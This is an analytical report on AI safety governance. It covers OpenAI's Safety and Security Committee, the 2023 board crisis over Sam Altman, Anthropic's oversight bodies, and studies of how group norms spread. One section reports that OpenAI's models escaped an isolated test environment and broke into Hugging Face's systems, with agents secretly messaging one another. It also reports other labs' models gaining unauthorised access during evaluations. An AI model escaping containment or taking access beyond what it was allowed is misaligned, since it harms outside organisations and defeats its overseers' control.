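Not For Private Gain also worried that the Foundation's finances might bias the SSC's decisions. The Foundation holds a warrant that will give it additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaign thought this deadline gave the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. SSC members have to ignore the warrant when they consider a release, but they still know about it.

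### What Kolter told the court

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had also asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, which caused delays too. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

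This testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than listen to briefings. Kolter had some reason to present his own committee as effective, but he was speaking in court, where a false account would have carried serious risks. He also mentioned a final review, which suggests that major releases normally wait for the committee. That fits a right to approve releases better than a power only to halt them.

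His testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, why, or what OpenAI changed as a result. A week's wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait for a better safeguard would both count as delays. The public also does not know how many releases the committee has reviewed, so two formal requests could be a large or small share of them.

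If managers have not resisted the committee, it could be because they respect it, because it has asked only for delays they could easily accept, or because they bring it models only when they expect it to agree. A request to hold back a flagship model for months while a rival released its own would be a much harder test.

Astra might have been that test. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. It did not mention the SSC there or in the safety overview it published two days later. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) that the committee had the final say on releasing Astra, but did not explain how the committee used that power.

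OpenAI has described several other pauses in 2026, again as its own decisions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* mentions a further pause in September in the training and evaluation of its most capable models. By November, OpenAI had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

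Kolter testified before any of these pauses, so his two formal requests concerned earlier models. The SSC may have pressed for some of the later delays in private. Managers may equally have acted first and left the committee little to do, in which case the pauses are evidence of the managers' caution rather than the committee's strength.

### What the chair can observe

Besides receiving briefings, the SSC's chair, Kolter, can observe the company's board and committee meetings. The agreement with California also entitles him to everything the company regularly shares with its board, and to anything else it shares with the board about AI safety and security.

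These rights let Kolter hear commercial discussions that a safety briefing would probably leave out. If the company's board discusses a launch date months before the safety tests are due to finish, he can see the pressure to meet that date as it builds. Committee members who also sit on the company's board hear the same discussions.

But the chair's rights depend on what managers tell the board, because he is entitled to what the board receives. If managers decide that an incident is too minor for the company's directors, the agreement doesn't require them to send it to Kolter, and he has no part in that decision.

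### When did the committee hear about the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The incident is therefore a good test of whether bad news reaches OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

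The table combines Not For Private Gain's chronology with statements that OpenAI (2026) published during its investigation. Fortune (2026) carried the statement of 24 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | The SSC's known role |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance | None known |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it | None known |
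| 4–7 July | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing | None known |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the break-in | OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the SSC on new controls |
| 24 July | OpenAI promised a technical report | OpenAI said the SSC was overseeing the review |
| 28 July | OpenAI published further findings | OpenAI said it would discuss the completed review with the SSC |
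| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report and a longer account of the incident | The longer account does not mention the SSC |

OpenAI's statements show that the committee knew about the incident by 21 July. In them, OpenAI does not say when managers first told the committee, whether it had heard about any of the earlier events, or what, if anything, it asked for or changed. Kolter had made no public comment on the summer's incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网.

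Managers cannot reasonably be expected to report every odd result to five part-time directors. In May, OpenAI's own staff did not understand what they were seeing. But staff knew that something had gone wrong when they decided, on 27 June and 7 July, to continue or resume the tests. A rule that managers must tell the SSC whenever a model gets around its containment could have given the committee two or three weeks to ask questions.

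Power over releases would not have helped much. One of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it might never have reached the SSC for a launch decision. The SSC also oversees OpenAI's safety practices in developing models, which should let it examine how the company runs its tests. The unpublished contract probably determines whether the SSC could have ordered staff to stop a test.

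The SSC oversaw OpenAI's review, so the reviewers would have found it awkward to ask whether the committee itself had been curious enough. OpenAI did bring in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to assess the models' behaviour. California's attorney general is better placed to ask about the directors. His office is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year.

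### Part-time members without their own staff

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The Foundation also had not appointed a chief executive. The campaign doubted that a committee of part-time directors could properly supervise safety at a company with so many recent incidents.

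A small staff could read full test results for the committee instead of summaries, notice when a promised test was missing, and check whether managers had done what they agreed to last time. One of OpenAI's critics, Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Bret Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* suggests that the Foundation's leaders may not have seen this as a priority. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so he may not have been thinking of oversight. But if the Foundation's committee is supposed to be able to overrule the company, the company can't be the only part that ensures safety.

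The agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the people, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably needs. *OpenAI Report Card* therefore goes a little too far in claiming that the agreement requires the Foundation itself to staff the committee properly. But if the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the Foundation can insist on staff for the SSC. If the committee still has none, the Foundation's board shares the blame.

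Staff on loan from the company would know its systems well, but they would later return to managers who control their pay and promotion. The SSC would be better off with at least a few people who report only to its members. They could work alongside the loaned staff and ask questions that an employee might avoid.

The internal teams that inform the committee have also been changing. In court, Kolter listed the preparedness team, which deals with OpenAI's framework for severe risks, among the company's safety groups. The *Financial Times* later reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems also announced in July that he was leaving, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

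Outside assessors may fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside. They would help the SSC most if they could report their findings to it directly, before a release, without managers editing them.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

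The committee also depends on employees who feel free to speak to it. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed published an open letter to the board, the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor AI models and protect open discussion of safety. They also warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

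OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why it dismissed them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* gives the researchers' accounts. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had asked the IT department to remove it.

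OpenAI replied that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and in ways that went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It announced four of them the following month.

OpenAI would not give details of the alleged violations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may avoid anything that looks similar, including a frank conversation with a director.

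An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a tester's concern has to pass through a team leader, the Safety Advisory Group and senior managers, and each passes on 80% of the concerns they receive. Only 51% would reach the SSC. If staff also raised 30% of all concerns directly with the committee, regardless of whether their managers passed them on, 66% would reach it. If fear then halved those direct conversations, the figure would fall to 59%, and lower still if testers also became more cautious with their own team leaders. This is why a committee at the end of a reporting chain should care whether staff feel safe talking to it informally.

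The researchers' letter offers some evidence of such contacts. It said that Balesni had coordinated with board members and executives in his work on monitoring AI models and received their support. It did not say whether any of these board members were on the SSC.

OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders, who are managers. A statement from the SSC would have meant more to worried employees, because the letter was partly an appeal to the committee over those managers' heads. The committee could also have reviewed the evidence behind the dismissals, since the dismissals affected people who had investigated a safety incident. It may have done so privately.

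OpenAI's first annual report could answer some of these questions. The company's agreement with California requires it to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not appeared by September. The agreement does not require the report to cover the SSC, but Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain how the committee learned of incidents, what it did about them, and what staff and money it has.

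### Anthropic's committee, board and trust

Anthropic's board sets the powers of its safety and risk committee and can generally change them. The company has no agreement with an attorney general that sets out those powers. If the committee can only make recommendations, its two members would need to persuade other directors to stop a release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for severe risks, has traditionally left release decisions to managers. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a manager in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. They had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. Anthropic has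 revised the policy since then, so the current procedure may differ.

That version gave directors and trustees a right to see the evidence before a release, but no formal right to approve the release. The directors could still have intervened, because a company's board can overrule its chief executive. They would have needed to call a meeting and win a vote before the launch, so a month's notice would have been much more useful than a day's.

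| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's safety and risk committee | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it halt a release? | Yes | Unclear | No, except by changing the board |
| Must it ignore shareholders' returns when deciding on safety? | Yes | No known rule | No, its purpose includes balancing them |
| Does it see the evidence before a release? | Yes, in briefings for major releases | The full board did under the 2024 policy | Yes, under the 2024 policy |
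| Has it delayed a release? | Twice by formal request, and at other times by asking for more data | Not known | Not known |

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios. Not For Private Gain says Meta's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considered OpenAI's incident the most serious. A fair test of each company's board is when managers told the directors about the incidents and what the directors then asked them to change.

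### What the law asks of boards

Neither European nor Californian rules require a board committee that can halt a release. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer. Under its safety and security chapter, companies should make a specific board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how they manage the most serious risks. Boards should also ensure that the people with such responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

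OpenAI's SSC seems to fit the first request, even though it belongs to the Foundation's board and not the company's. The second request is harder to meet if the critics are right that the committee lacks staff. Anthropic's safety and risk committee also looks like the kind of body the code describes, because the code calls for oversight but does not require a veto.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) leaves the design of the board to the company. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, describe the internal governance that implements it, and follow what they publish. A committee's powers therefore matter under this law mainly if the company writes them into its framework.

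OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both sets of rules in May. It includes a section on who is responsible for managing risk. The campaign Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the older *Preparedness Framework*, partly because it does not give the Safety Advisory Group the job of judging whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. But the campaign points out that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so a duty found only in the older one may be harder to enforce.

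SB 53 gives directors one source of information that managers cannot simply withhold. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. At least once a quarter, they must share those reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Kolter is not a director of OpenAI Group PBC, but he has a right to whatever the company regularly shares with its board, so he should receive these reports too.

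## What happens when directors oppose the chief executive

Directors who no longer trust a chief executive can dismiss them, which goes further than delaying a release. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. It had the legal authority and the votes, but Altman returned as chief executive five days later, and three of the four directors who had voted against him soon lost their seats.

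Most of the detail about Sam Altman's dismissal comes from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, and the rest from news reports and OpenAI's statements. Many of the witnesses were defending their own conduct, and some had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, valued his OpenAI holding at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

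### Nine directors become six

At the start of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members. Three were managers: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever. The other six were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd.

Three of the outsiders left that year for unrelated reasons. Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had investments in other AI companies that created possible conflicts of interest. Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, told a friend that she had to resign because of Musk's rival AI effort, according to text messages reported in ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president.

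According to news reports at the time, the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. The board now had three managers and three outsiders, so one more director could have decided any vote that divided the two groups.

Departures had reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes were now a majority and a dismissal was possible. In an October 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most board members were not obviously friendly with Altman, which was the case after the departures.

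### The four who voted to dismiss him

| Director | How they came to the board | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Joined in 2018 as an outside director | Runs Quora, a customer and competitor of OpenAI |
| Tasha McCauley | Joined in November 2018; technology entrepreneur | Had served on the board of a charity linked to effective altruism |
| Helen Toner | Joined in 2021; AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work |
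| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder | Employee and shareholder who worked under Altman |

Unlike Sutskever, the three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they were financially independent. Sutskever was voting to dismiss his boss at some risk to his shares, though he testified that he was not worried about losing them.

OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever closely about Toner's ties to Open Philanthropy, which was associated with Holden Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. The article was evidence of independent judgement, since few directors will criticise their own organisation in public, but it also gave her colleagues a reason to doubt her loyalty.

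### The argument over who should stay on the board

The article started a dispute about Toner's seat. Sutskever discussed her departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. McCauley testified that Altman misled another director by claiming that McCauley also wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

McCauley's supposed opinion mattered because her vote could have given Toner's opponents a majority. If a simple majority could remove a director, they needed four of the six votes, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have made three.

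Brockman testified that he had favoured removing Toner and either removing D'Angelo or having him recuse himself. Quora's chatbot app was a reasonable ground for D'Angelo's recusal from decisions about competing products, but removing him would also have taken away his vote on Altman. If only Toner had been removed, the other three critics could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman three to two. If D'Angelo had been removed as well, the board would have split two to two and Altman would have kept his job.

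Both sides were therefore trying to settle the argument by changing who was on the board, or at least considering it, and the directors who wanted Altman out acted first.

### What the directors said they had not been told

The board's complaint was mainly about information. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that Toner, in testimony, cited problems with Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes and the concerns that two of his senior managers had raised.

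Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said the directors had not heard about it from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Particle News' *Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman misled her on safety review* reported that Zilis, who was still on the board, also criticised the lack of notice. OpenAI's managers may not have expected ChatGPT to be important, since it put a chat interface on existing technology, but directors who learn of a product after its release cannot ask beforehand whether it is safe.

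In a second example, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was asked to assume that this account was true. He told the court that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but his point is a good one, because a harmless result would not help the directors judge whether the next report from the same person was reliable.

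Directors also worried about Altman's financial interests. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that OpenAI had dealings with the payments firm Stripe, the chip company Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, and that Altman held stakes in all three. Zilis had raised concerns about a proposed deal with Helion.

McCauley said the directors dismissed the chief executive rather than reprimanding him because they had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them. The nonprofit board's job was to oversee the company beneath it, and it could do so only if he kept it informed.

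### How strong was the evidence?

Sutskever set out the case against Altman in a 52-page memo, which he sent to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner by disappearing email. He began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against one another.

The memo's serious weakness was that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever accepted her account of what other people had said without asking them. He had not spoken to the company lawyer whose advice Altman had supposedly misreported, and in the deposition he said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. The memo suggested several people the directors might interview, but he knew of no discussion about doing so.

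Sutskever had kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This need for secrecy explains some of the gaps in the directors' inquiry, since every extra interview would have made a leak more likely. But it also meant that the directors decided without hearing Altman's side. Sutskever later said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was in such matters, and that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

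Altman denied the central charge, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, which is plausible given how little the directors had told him.

The trial did not resolve the disagreement. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found after about two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. He was challenging OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure, so even a verdict for him might not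 have decided whether Altman had misled his directors. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman fight heads to appeal with core claims untested* reported that the case would continue.

### Five days in November

The directors voted on 16 November and announced the decision the next day. They also took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive.

The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that they refused to tell him more in private. Giving examples might have exposed Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence and was now running the company. But without examples, staff and investors could not judge whether the decision was reasonable.

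Altman and Brockman could meanwhile give their own version of events. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that the two men were phoning employees and describing "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

Over the weekend the directors looked for a way to keep the company going. One idea was to merge with Anthropic, which would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered a call that included Dario and Daniela Amodei. He said that Toner was the director who most supported the merger, and that he himself was very unhappy about it. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

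Even if the directors had good reasons to consider a merger, the talks weakened their position. Altman's supporters could point out that the board had dismissed him and then discussed handing OpenAI to its main rival, where one director had social ties.

Microsoft then weakened the board's position much more by proposing to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff into a new subsidiary. It had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year and supplied the computing power OpenAI needed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not demanded Altman's return and had been trying to stabilise OpenAI while preparing for the worst.

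Nadella's offer made it easy for employees to leave, whether or not he intended that. More than 750 of them, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had financial reasons to sign, because the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. By then the board had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch.

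Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. In principle, she had a point, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a company it considers harmful.

But OpenAI's collapse would probably not have stopped the work. The same researchers would have continued it at Microsoft, with plenty of computing power and no nonprofit board above them. The directors could enforce their decision only by letting OpenAI fall apart, which would have left them with nothing to oversee.

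Investors added to the pressure, although they had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate Altman. She said a company lawyer had warned that the directors could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI failed. She disagreed because the nonprofit's mission came before the company's survival.

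The directors' side then split. Sutskever and Murati, the two people who had supplied the evidence against Altman, now wanted him back. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and later explained that he did not want the company to be destroyed. Murati backed Altman's return because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart.

### Who chose the new board?

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay (Fortune, 2024). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first.

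The old directors and Altman negotiated these terms, so neither side chose the new board alone. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff claimed that Nadella had been instrumental in choosing it, which goes further than Nadella's own account. The old directors kept D'Angelo on the board and got Altman to accept an investigation of the events, but the new directors took office on the understanding that Altman would be chief executive.

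Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that it concerned her that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Her description fit Taylor and Summers, whose experience was in technology companies and economics, but it fits the board less well now that Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have joined.

### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to oversee the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full results.

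According to the summary, the old board acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, but his conduct did not require it to do so. The directors dismissed him because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of development or the company's finances. They acted quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and they did not expect the decision to destabilise the company.

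The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined it.

WilmerHale's criticism of the process is fairly credible because it matches Sutskever's later sworn testimony. The statement about safety is easier to misread. The directors did not dismiss Altman because they judged a particular model too dangerous, but some of their complaints were about whether he told the truth about safety reviews. Overseers who cannot rely on what they are told about those reviews can do little about safety.

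How the review was set up also deserves some scepticism. Its overseers, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board under the same agreement that restored Altman, and finding that he should be removed would have reopened the crisis within months of their arrival. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he was too distant from the investigation to judge its integrity. Publishing the full findings would have let others judge the investigation's integrity.

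### Did the directors lose because they were weak or because they were careless?

On one reading, independent directors did their job and stronger parties overruled them. They had four of the six votes and, as WilmerHale confirmed, the legal right to act. The people who reversed the decision had no votes on the board, but they controlled the staff, money and computers that OpenAI needed to operate.

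On the other reading, the board had enough power and wasted it. The directors relied on second-hand evidence, gave almost no explanation and had not settled on a successor. They apparently did not ask how Microsoft or the staff would react. If they had interviewed the people named in the memo, written a detailed statement and prepared Microsoft, the board might have kept enough employees to survive.

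Murati's behaviour helps decide between these readings. She knew the complaints against Altman better than almost anyone and believed he had misled her, yet she supported his return once she thought the company might collapse. A fuller explanation would not have changed her mind at that stage, because she already had one. This suggests that by the time of the employees' letter, the directors had no good options.

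The episode does not show that the directors would have lost whatever they did. If they had given convincing examples on the first day, fewer people might have signed, and Murati might never have faced the choice. The most likely explanation is that the board's mistakes started the revolt and its lack of practical power made the revolt impossible to survive. Ordinary companies can also lose staff after dismissing a popular chief executive, but few have a partner ready to hire everyone within days.

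The directors may have been wrong about Altman, in which case the employees' reaction corrected a bad decision. But the employees could not have known this when they signed the letter, because they had not seen the evidence. The letter shows that they trusted Altman and feared for OpenAI, but it is little evidence of whether he had been honest with the board.

Dismissal is also the hardest test of directors' power. Employees are much less likely to resign over a safety committee's three-week delay to a model than over a chief executive's dismissal. Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's managers accepted his committee's requests for delay is therefore consistent with Altman's reinstatement in 2023. Directors may be able to win many small disagreements with a chief executive they could not remove.

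### Which later rules would have helped?

Several of OpenAI's later rules deal with problems that the crisis exposed, although its directors and the attorneys general also had other reasons for adopting them. After the WilmerHale review, the new board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. The Safety and Security Committee and the restructuring agreements followed.

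| Failure in 2023 | Later rule | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directors learned of ChatGPT's launch late | The safety committee receives a briefing before major releases, and its chair can observe the company's board | Managers prepare most of the information |
| Murati said Altman misled her about a safety review | The committee can halt a release | It may not know that managers skipped a review |
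| The board depended on two managers for evidence | Whistleblower hotline; regular contact between the committee and safety staff | Employees may fear retaliation |
| Directors worried about undisclosed financial interests | Stronger conflict-of-interest policy | The board still judges its own members' conflicts |
| A lawyer reportedly told directors that they had a duty to keep the company alive | Directors must consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Dismissing a chief executive may not count as such a decision |
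| Staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft | None | The same thing could happen again |

The problem in the last row is the most important, and it would be hard to fix with a rule. OpenAI cannot forbid its employees to resign, and California, where it is based, generally does not let companies stop former employees from joining a competitor. The board could prepare by keeping a successor ready and agreeing in advance what it would tell staff and major partners. OpenAI has not published anything that shows whether the board has done this.

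Dismissing Altman again would take more votes, because the Foundation's board now has eleven members and six would have to agree. Nearly all eleven joined after his return. The larger board is less likely to act hastily on one manager's evidence, but also less likely to act at all. The restructuring added another step, because Altman now runs OpenAI Group PBC, whose own board would normally decide whether to dismiss him. If that board refused, the Foundation's directors would have to replace enough of its members to change the decision.

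Anthropic's directors would face much the same problem if they tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. The company's trust can change who sits on the board but has no power to keep researchers from leaving. Six other founders hold influential positions or large shareholdings, and several might leave with him. Now that the company is publicly traded, a falling share price would also put pressure on the directors from the first hour of trading, before they had time to explain their decision.

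## How newcomers take on a group's norms

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. That year, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, and Christopher Stubbs became one of its trustees. Each entered a group with existing norms, such as how much evidence to expect before a release and how openly to disagree with managers. Newcomers must learn some of these norms to be useful, but they might also learn which questions irritate the group and stop asking them.

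Psychologists have studied socialisation mainly in small laboratory groups of students. Management researchers and economists have looked for related kinds of conformity on ordinary company boards and at the US Federal Reserve. These findings apply to AI safety overseers only by analogy.

### The five phases of membership

In the model that the psychologists Richard Moreland and John Levine proposed in 1982, a group and each of its members keep judging how rewarding they find each other, a process called evaluation. Both sides consider the past, present and likely future of the relationship and compare it with the alternatives. Favourable evaluations raise commitment, the wish to keep the relationship going. When commitment rises or falls far enough, the person goes through a role transition, in which they move into a new role and the group starts to treat them differently.

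University of Debrecen's *Group socialization* lists five phases and the member's role in each. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Phase | Role | What happens | Example on a safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Prospective member | The group looks for recruits, and the candidate looks for a suitable group | A candidate talks to several directors before accepting |
| Socialisation | New member | The group tries to fit the newcomer to its ways, and the newcomer tries to change them | The first briefings and decisions |
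| Maintenance | Full member | Both sides negotiate over the member's role | The member leads the committee's work on cyber risks |
| Resocialisation | Marginal member | Commitment has fallen, and the two sides either repair the relationship or part | Colleagues stop consulting a director who often objects |
| Remembrance | Ex-member | Both sides look back on the relationship | Stories about the director teach successors what the group will tolerate |

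Company directors seem to evaluate boards in this way. Shakya, a finance researcher, cites interviews from 2009 in which new directors said they had checked that they could work well with the other members before accepting a seat. After joining, they kept judging whether to stay, and resigned from boards they thought ineffective. Such resignations can leave an ineffective board with only the directors who are willing to tolerate its problems.

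Helen Toner's last weeks on OpenAI's board in 2023, when colleagues discussed her departure after her critical article, look like the fourth phase.

The model works best for long-lasting groups whose members talk to each other regularly, according to the University of Debrecen. It may fit a committee of part-time directors only loosely. It also does not predict how far a particular newcomer's views will move, a question psychologists have tried to answer by experiment.

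### Experiments with a moving light

A small, still light in a completely dark room appears to move because the eye has nothing to compare it with. Psychologists call this the autokinetic illusion. It suits research on norms because people can check their estimates of the movement only against other people's estimates.

In 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used the illusion to find out how long a false belief would survive after the people who introduced it had left. MacNeil and Sherif describe the method in *Norm change over subject generations*. Participants sat 8 feet from the light and estimated aloud how far it moved. Without interference, their estimates averaged about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell then planted collaborators who posed as participants and reported 15 or 16 inches.

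The experiment had six conditions. Two were controls without plants, in which people judged the light alone or in threes. In the other four, groups of two to four people included one to three plants at the start. Each round of judgements counted as a generation, after which an unsuspecting participant replaced one plant. Once all the plants had gone, new participants replaced the earlier ones in turn. The condition with the most plants began with three plants and one real participant, so its fourth generation was the first without plants.

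The newcomers picked up the exaggeration and passed it on, and it lasted for several replacements after the final plant left. But estimates fell quickly towards the natural 4 inches in every condition that had started with plants. The number of plants made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had thought that the strongest conditions might keep the false norm going indefinitely. They explained the decline by suggesting that each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people already in the room, and the next newcomer learned from those lower guesses.

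The review *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* stresses that Jacobs and Campbell's norm survived the replacement of everyone who began it. MacNeil and Sherif were more struck by how soon it collapsed, and suspected that Jacobs and Campbell had chosen an unbelievable norm. Hardly anyone in that small room would naturally have seen 15 inches of movement, and a range of only one inch did not allow for individual variation.

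They therefore ran their own version with high school students, a greater distance from the light and more room for variation. In some groups, three plants gave estimates of 9 to 15 inches, centred on 12. In others, the plants' estimates ran from 15 to 21 inches, centred on 18. Groups without plants averaged about 5 inches. The table shows how the groups of four changed as one member left after each generation.

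| Generation | Plants present | 12-inch norm: group's average estimate | 12-inch norm: newest member's estimates within the taught range | 18-inch norm: group's average estimate | 18-inch norm: newest member's estimates within the taught range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 11.8 inches | 99% | 17.4 inches | 95% |
| 3 | 1 | 11.8 inches | 95% | 16.9 inches | 69% |
| 4 | 0 | 11.2 inches | 93% | 15.9 inches | 55% |
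| 7 | 0 | 9.9 inches | 70% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| 11 | 0 | 7.3 inches | 25% | 6.5 inches | 0% |

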